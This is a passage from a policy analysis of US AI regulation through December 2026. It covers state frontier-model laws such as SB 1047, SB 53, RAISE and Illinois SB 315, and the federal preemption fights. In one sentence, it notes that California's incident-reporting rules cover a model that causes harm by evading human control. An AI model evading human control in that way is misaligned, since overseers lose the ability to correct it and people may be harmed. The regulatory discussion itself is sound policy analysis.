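
The critics were largely right that Colorado had passed a flawed law, but what happened next weakens their case that only Congress can fix such mistakes. Colorado replaced its own law before it took effect, and other states avoided copying it. The correction did take two years, and the uncertainty hurt companies, which had to prepare for rules that might never apply.

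States continued to turn to narrower bills in 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes new state measures on chatbots, children and employers' use of AI. Under Connecticut's 2026 law, for instance, using an automated tool is no defense to a claim of employment discrimination, and courts may count a company's bias testing in its favor.

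Narrower laws can still differ. If the retailer also hires in California, regulations there require it to let people opt out of automated decisions, which Colorado's law doesn't require.

### SB 1047 and the argument about regulating models

California's SB 1047 addressed a different risk, that someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Kohler and Klaus (2024) explain in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers would have had to publish and follow safety protocols, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

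The R Street Institute welcomed the veto the next day. It argued that regulation should address what AI systems do in the real world, not "bottle up underlying system capabilities". It said that federal agencies already oversee AI in aircraft, medicines and cars, and that people who suffer harm can sue. It also objected that the bill would reach companies outside California, and that similar laws elsewhere would create a compliance nightmare.

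In a later commentary, *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*, the R Street Institute acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill, for instance by removing a proposed Frontier Model Division, but it still expected plenty of red tape. It recommended that states instead pass a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, under which a state would set up an AI office, look for gaps in its existing laws, and let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules.

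Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the bill mostly turned voluntary promises into requirements, since leading developers had already agreed to test their models. Kohler and Klaus add that developers must already take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, which is part of the system R Street prefers. The remaining disagreement is whether to regulate before harm occurs or rely on lawsuits afterward. Lawsuits work reasonably well when a faulty product injures a few people, and the prospect of paying damages encourages caution. They work much less well for an attack that kills thousands, because the company may be unable to pay and money can't undo the harm. R Street correctly called such harms hypothetical, but a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be in place before one happens.

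After the veto, R Street hoped states would avoid regulating models and expected them to pursue bills like Colorado's instead. But Colorado's approach faded, and frontier-model laws returned in a lighter form in California, New York and Illinois.

### What SB 53 lets California do

Newsom signed one of these lighter laws, SB 53, in 2025. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* called the law scaled back but still problematic, saying it gave state agencies "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe".

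That would amount to a licensing system, and SB 53 doesn't appear to contain one. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) analyzed the bill as it stood in July 2025. That version required developers to publish their safety protocols and a report on each major new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It did not restrict the release of models. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes SB 53, now in force, similarly, as requiring published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

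The July version did give the attorney general discretion to change the threshold for which developers had to publish and report, but no power to judge whether a product was safe. R Street's description would have been more accurate for the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

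### How far the frontier laws diverge

The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws are a useful test of the patchwork argument because they cover the same few companies and the same risks. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

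These differences don't prevent a developer from complying with all three laws. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by filing within 72 hours, though a report written that quickly will contain less information and may need a follow-up. The 2025 versions of the California and New York bills required reports for similar events, including theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behavior), but California's also covered a model that caused harm by evading human control. The Illinois audit is an added expense, and a developer would pay for it even if no other state had a frontier law.

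The burden on small firms, which was central to Pugh's argument, is largely absent here. The Paypers reports that the RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Seed-stage startups fall far below that threshold, and companies above it can afford to track three laws.

Thierer's concern about large states is more persuasive. He told the House subcommittee that states can't serve as laboratories when one or two of them effectively set the rules for everyone. A developer is unlikely to build a separate, less carefully documented model for Ohio, so the strictest state's requirements will tend to apply nationwide. California has a stronger claim than most states to regulate these companies because most of the leading ones are based there, but people in other states can't vote for its legislators.

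He also argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models, and that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology should oversee them. The Carnegie Endowment, which is generally skeptical of sweeping preemption, agrees that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, but adds that state experiments with transparency rules may be valuable in the near term.

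## Federal preemption and the 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws

Pugh and Thierer both wanted Congress to override state laws. Pugh asked for a federal privacy law to replace the state ones, while Thierer was willing to suspend state AI rules before Congress had written its own. Members of Congress have argued over versions of these two approaches since spring 2025, and by December 2026 they had enacted neither.

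### Pugh's design for a federal privacy law

In his March 2025 comments, published by R Street Institute, Pugh recommended that a privacy law preempt state privacy frameworks in clear language, leave room for states to legislate in selected areas, and include a section stating that Congress intends to set a national standard.

The statement of intent is meant to guide the courts, because Pugh worried that states would use any ambiguity to keep regulating privacy. He thought an earlier bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, left such ambiguity. In his 2024 statement, he praised the draft American Privacy Rights Act for addressing this with a section that "expressly preempts laws of a State".

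The exceptions are harder to write. R Street's earlier research had identified ten areas to leave to the states, and the 2024 draft preserved state criminal law, contract law and surveillance laws, among others. Pugh accepted this but warned that the exceptions must not become a "backdoor" to comprehensive state regulation. That could easily happen with an exception as broad as "civil law", which the January 2025 explainer by Pugh and Ward gives as an example of an area for the states. Read literally, it covers most state privacy statutes.

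Pugh wanted the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, or both to enforce the law. Companies that followed recognized best practices would get some legal protection, and companies that fixed a violation could avoid penalties. He opposed a private right of action, which would let people sue companies that mishandled their data, because of "the potential for abuse".

Under this design, states could no longer write privacy rules but might still be allowed to enforce federal ones. Congress has made this kind of bargain before. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe how food manufacturers sought preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own nutrition labels. Congress wrote tough federal labeling rules and let states enforce but not change them.

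Pugh also wanted the privacy law to cover all technologies alike, with AI-specific measures "considered separately where gaps emerge in existing law". Such a law would leave most state AI laws in place, except perhaps where they regulate personal data.

### Thierer's learning period

Thierer sent the same House working group his own proposal a week later. He preferred that Congress preempt state AI rules comprehensively, but he doubted that members could agree on what a federal AI framework should contain. He therefore proposed a "learning period moratorium" that would stop new AI rules for a fixed time. This would give small companies and open-source developers room to experiment, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed regulation.

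He offered two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on internet access and online commerce. A 2004 law, which expires in 2028, has kept federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight while the industry is new.

Neither law is a close match. As the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the tax law covered one well-defined activity. The spaceflight law restrained federal agencies, not states. Congress also made the tax moratorium permanent in 2016.

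Thierer's version would have paused new federal AI rules along with state ones. The moratorium the House passed seven weeks later, in the budget bill H.R. 1, applied only to states and their cities and counties.

### One hiring law under both proposals

Suppose a state passes a law on hiring with four provisions. A federal privacy law of the kind Pugh wanted and the H.R. 1 moratorium would have nearly opposite effects on it:

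| Provision of the state law | Pugh's privacy law | H.R. 1 moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Software companies must document how they tested an AI hiring program for bias | Still applies | Suspended |
| Employers must tell applicants that a program will score them | Probably still applies | Suspended |
| Any business must delete a person's data on request | Replaced by a federal rule, if that rule covers job applicants | Still applies |
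| Employers may not discriminate, whatever method they use | Still applies | Still applies |

The moratorium would have applied to the hiring program because it covered "automated decision systems", including any that issue a score to materially influence a human decision. The state could not have enforced its testing and notice rules for ten years, and H.R. 1 contained no federal equivalents. An applicant could still have sued for discrimination, but she might never have learned that a program had scored her.

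Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid this problem by writing technology-neutral laws, for example by strengthening discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That might not have worked, because the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system also covered statistical modeling and data analytics. A state would have been safer applying the same rule to every method of judging applicants, including a manager reading résumés, but an annual bias test designed for software makes little sense for a manager.

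### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The House text exempted laws that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, as well as laws meant mainly to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. States could also enforce requirements that federal law imposed and charge reasonable fees based on their costs. The House text also exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, left that exemption out of his Senate version.

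Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws doesn't obviously affect federal spending.

After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states expand internet service. The change was meant to require states to accept the pause if they wanted new broadband funds. The bill added $500 million, but the Center for American Progress argued that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk and that the ban would still have applied to every state.

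Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then proposed a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and added exemptions. Blackburn soon turned against it, saying Congress shouldn't block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

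Opposition to preemption was narrower than the margin suggests. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the result to how sponsors drafted the moratorium to fit the budget rules, and says that many senators were still open to limiting state AI laws. Cruz promised to try again.

### Arguments over the pause

Thierer's argument about time to learn has some force. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, opposes a broad moratorium but agrees that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules. But state laws are one of the ways policymakers learn. If no state may require bias tests for hiring programs, nobody finds out what the tests cost or how often they catch a faulty program. Frazier and Thierer reply that states could still experiment with technology-neutral laws, but those experiments would reveal little about rules written for AI.

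Ten years is also a long time in AI. The Center for American Progress noted that large language models didn't exist a decade earlier. A legislator deciding in 2015 which AI laws to suspend until 2025 would not have known what those laws would need to cover.

One argument for preemption is that companies sell AI across state lines, and the Constitution gives Congress power over that trade. In a November article, R Street Institute (2025) compared the patchwork of state AI laws to the conflicting trade policies that states adopted in the 1780s, before the Constitution. The commerce argument is most persuasive for frontier models, but the moratorium also covered uses such as mortgage applications and self-driving cars, where Fu and Phillips-Robins think states have traditional advantages in making policy.

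R Street also warned that slower American development would help China spread AI systems built for censorship and control. But the same article reported that companies were on course to spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, when states were considering over 1,100 AI proposals. Heavier rules might still have slowed investment later. R Street cited an estimate that Colorado's law would mean 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. That estimate covers one demanding law, which Colorado has since replaced, and doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws.

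Opponents objected most to the lack of federal protections. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". Frazier and Thierer answer that fraud, civil rights and product liability laws would have continued to apply. They add that Congress left airlines mostly to the market when it preempted state airline rules in 1978.

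Bullock's reply on airlines is convincing. The 1978 law was narrow and left in place state laws on matters such as damaged luggage and airport zoning. A law as broad as the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly every rule written specifically for airplanes. By 1978, Congress also had decades of experience with air travel to help it decide which rules to remove.

The moratorium may also have been unconstitutional. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private companies or people in it. The moratorium never became law, so no court decided whether it met this test.

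Both sides acknowledged that the moratorium's scope was somewhat unclear. Its text didn't define "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer wrote that it wasn't clear whether voluntary state programs would count. They expected courts to read unclear language narrowly, in the states' favor. The Center for American Progress was more worried about the years before a ruling, when private companies could have sued to enforce the moratorium and states might have avoided passing laws for fear of being sued.

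The objection about states' traditional powers was strongest against Cruz's version. It had no exemption for criminal laws, so it might have blocked a Utah law that extended the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. It could also have prevented legislatures from setting rules on how their own courts use AI. Sponsors added some exceptions and could add more to fix these cases, but they have to anticipate each one. Bullock compares this to deciding which level of government should license electricians a few years after the invention of electric power.

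### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. R Street supported the attempt, but it now suggested combining a multi-year pause with federal rules on matters such as model safety, transparency and chatbots used by children. This differed considerably from the pause Thierer had proposed in April, and it was politically sensible. Bullock argued that outside a budget bill, preemption would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and that Republicans would have to offer real federal rules to get them. He also correctly expected the defense bill attempt to fail.

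President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order mainly does two things. It requires the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks. Cruz had tried a similar link to broadband funding. R Street had suggested both tactics in November but said it would be better for Congress to act.

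On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection" the same day. Neither the framework, which was a recommendation, nor the FTC's July statement on Colorado, which is still a proposal, changed state law.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had co-chaired the House AI task force that Pugh addressed in June 2024. LawAI notes that he had also supported the 2025 moratorium, so his agreement to substantial federal duties was a concession.

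Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

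More of the hypothetical hiring law would survive under this draft than under the moratorium. Employers would still have to notify applicants, because that rule concerns the use of AI. The software company might no longer have to document its bias tests, since a court could see that duty as regulating AI development. If the duty were preempted, the federal rules on catastrophic risk would not replace it.

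Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling. LawAI thought Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state laws only on three subjects for which it also sets federal rules: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws protecting minors, so the hiring law would remain in force.

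The federal rules in the bargain also became stricter. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days after a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, after a final one. R Street had criticized California's SB 53 for supposedly giving state agencies this kind of power.

Like Pugh's plan for privacy, the July bill matches the preemption to federal rules, lists what states may still do, and lets state attorneys general help enforce the federal law. The summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations but says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which governors have already signed. A court might have to decide whether those laws count as new.

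### Preemption in December 2026

The R Street Institute predicted in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that narrow AI bills would have the best chance of advancing. Even narrow bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

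After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19 that calls for "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. Pugh had opposed this arrangement for privacy laws. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which may be hard when, for example, New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports.

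As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The executive order remains in force, but Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the administration's legal theories as something to watch for. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws and Colorado's replacement law all take effect on January 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on January 3, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

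Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any such law will probably need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. It will also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump still opposed AI regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).
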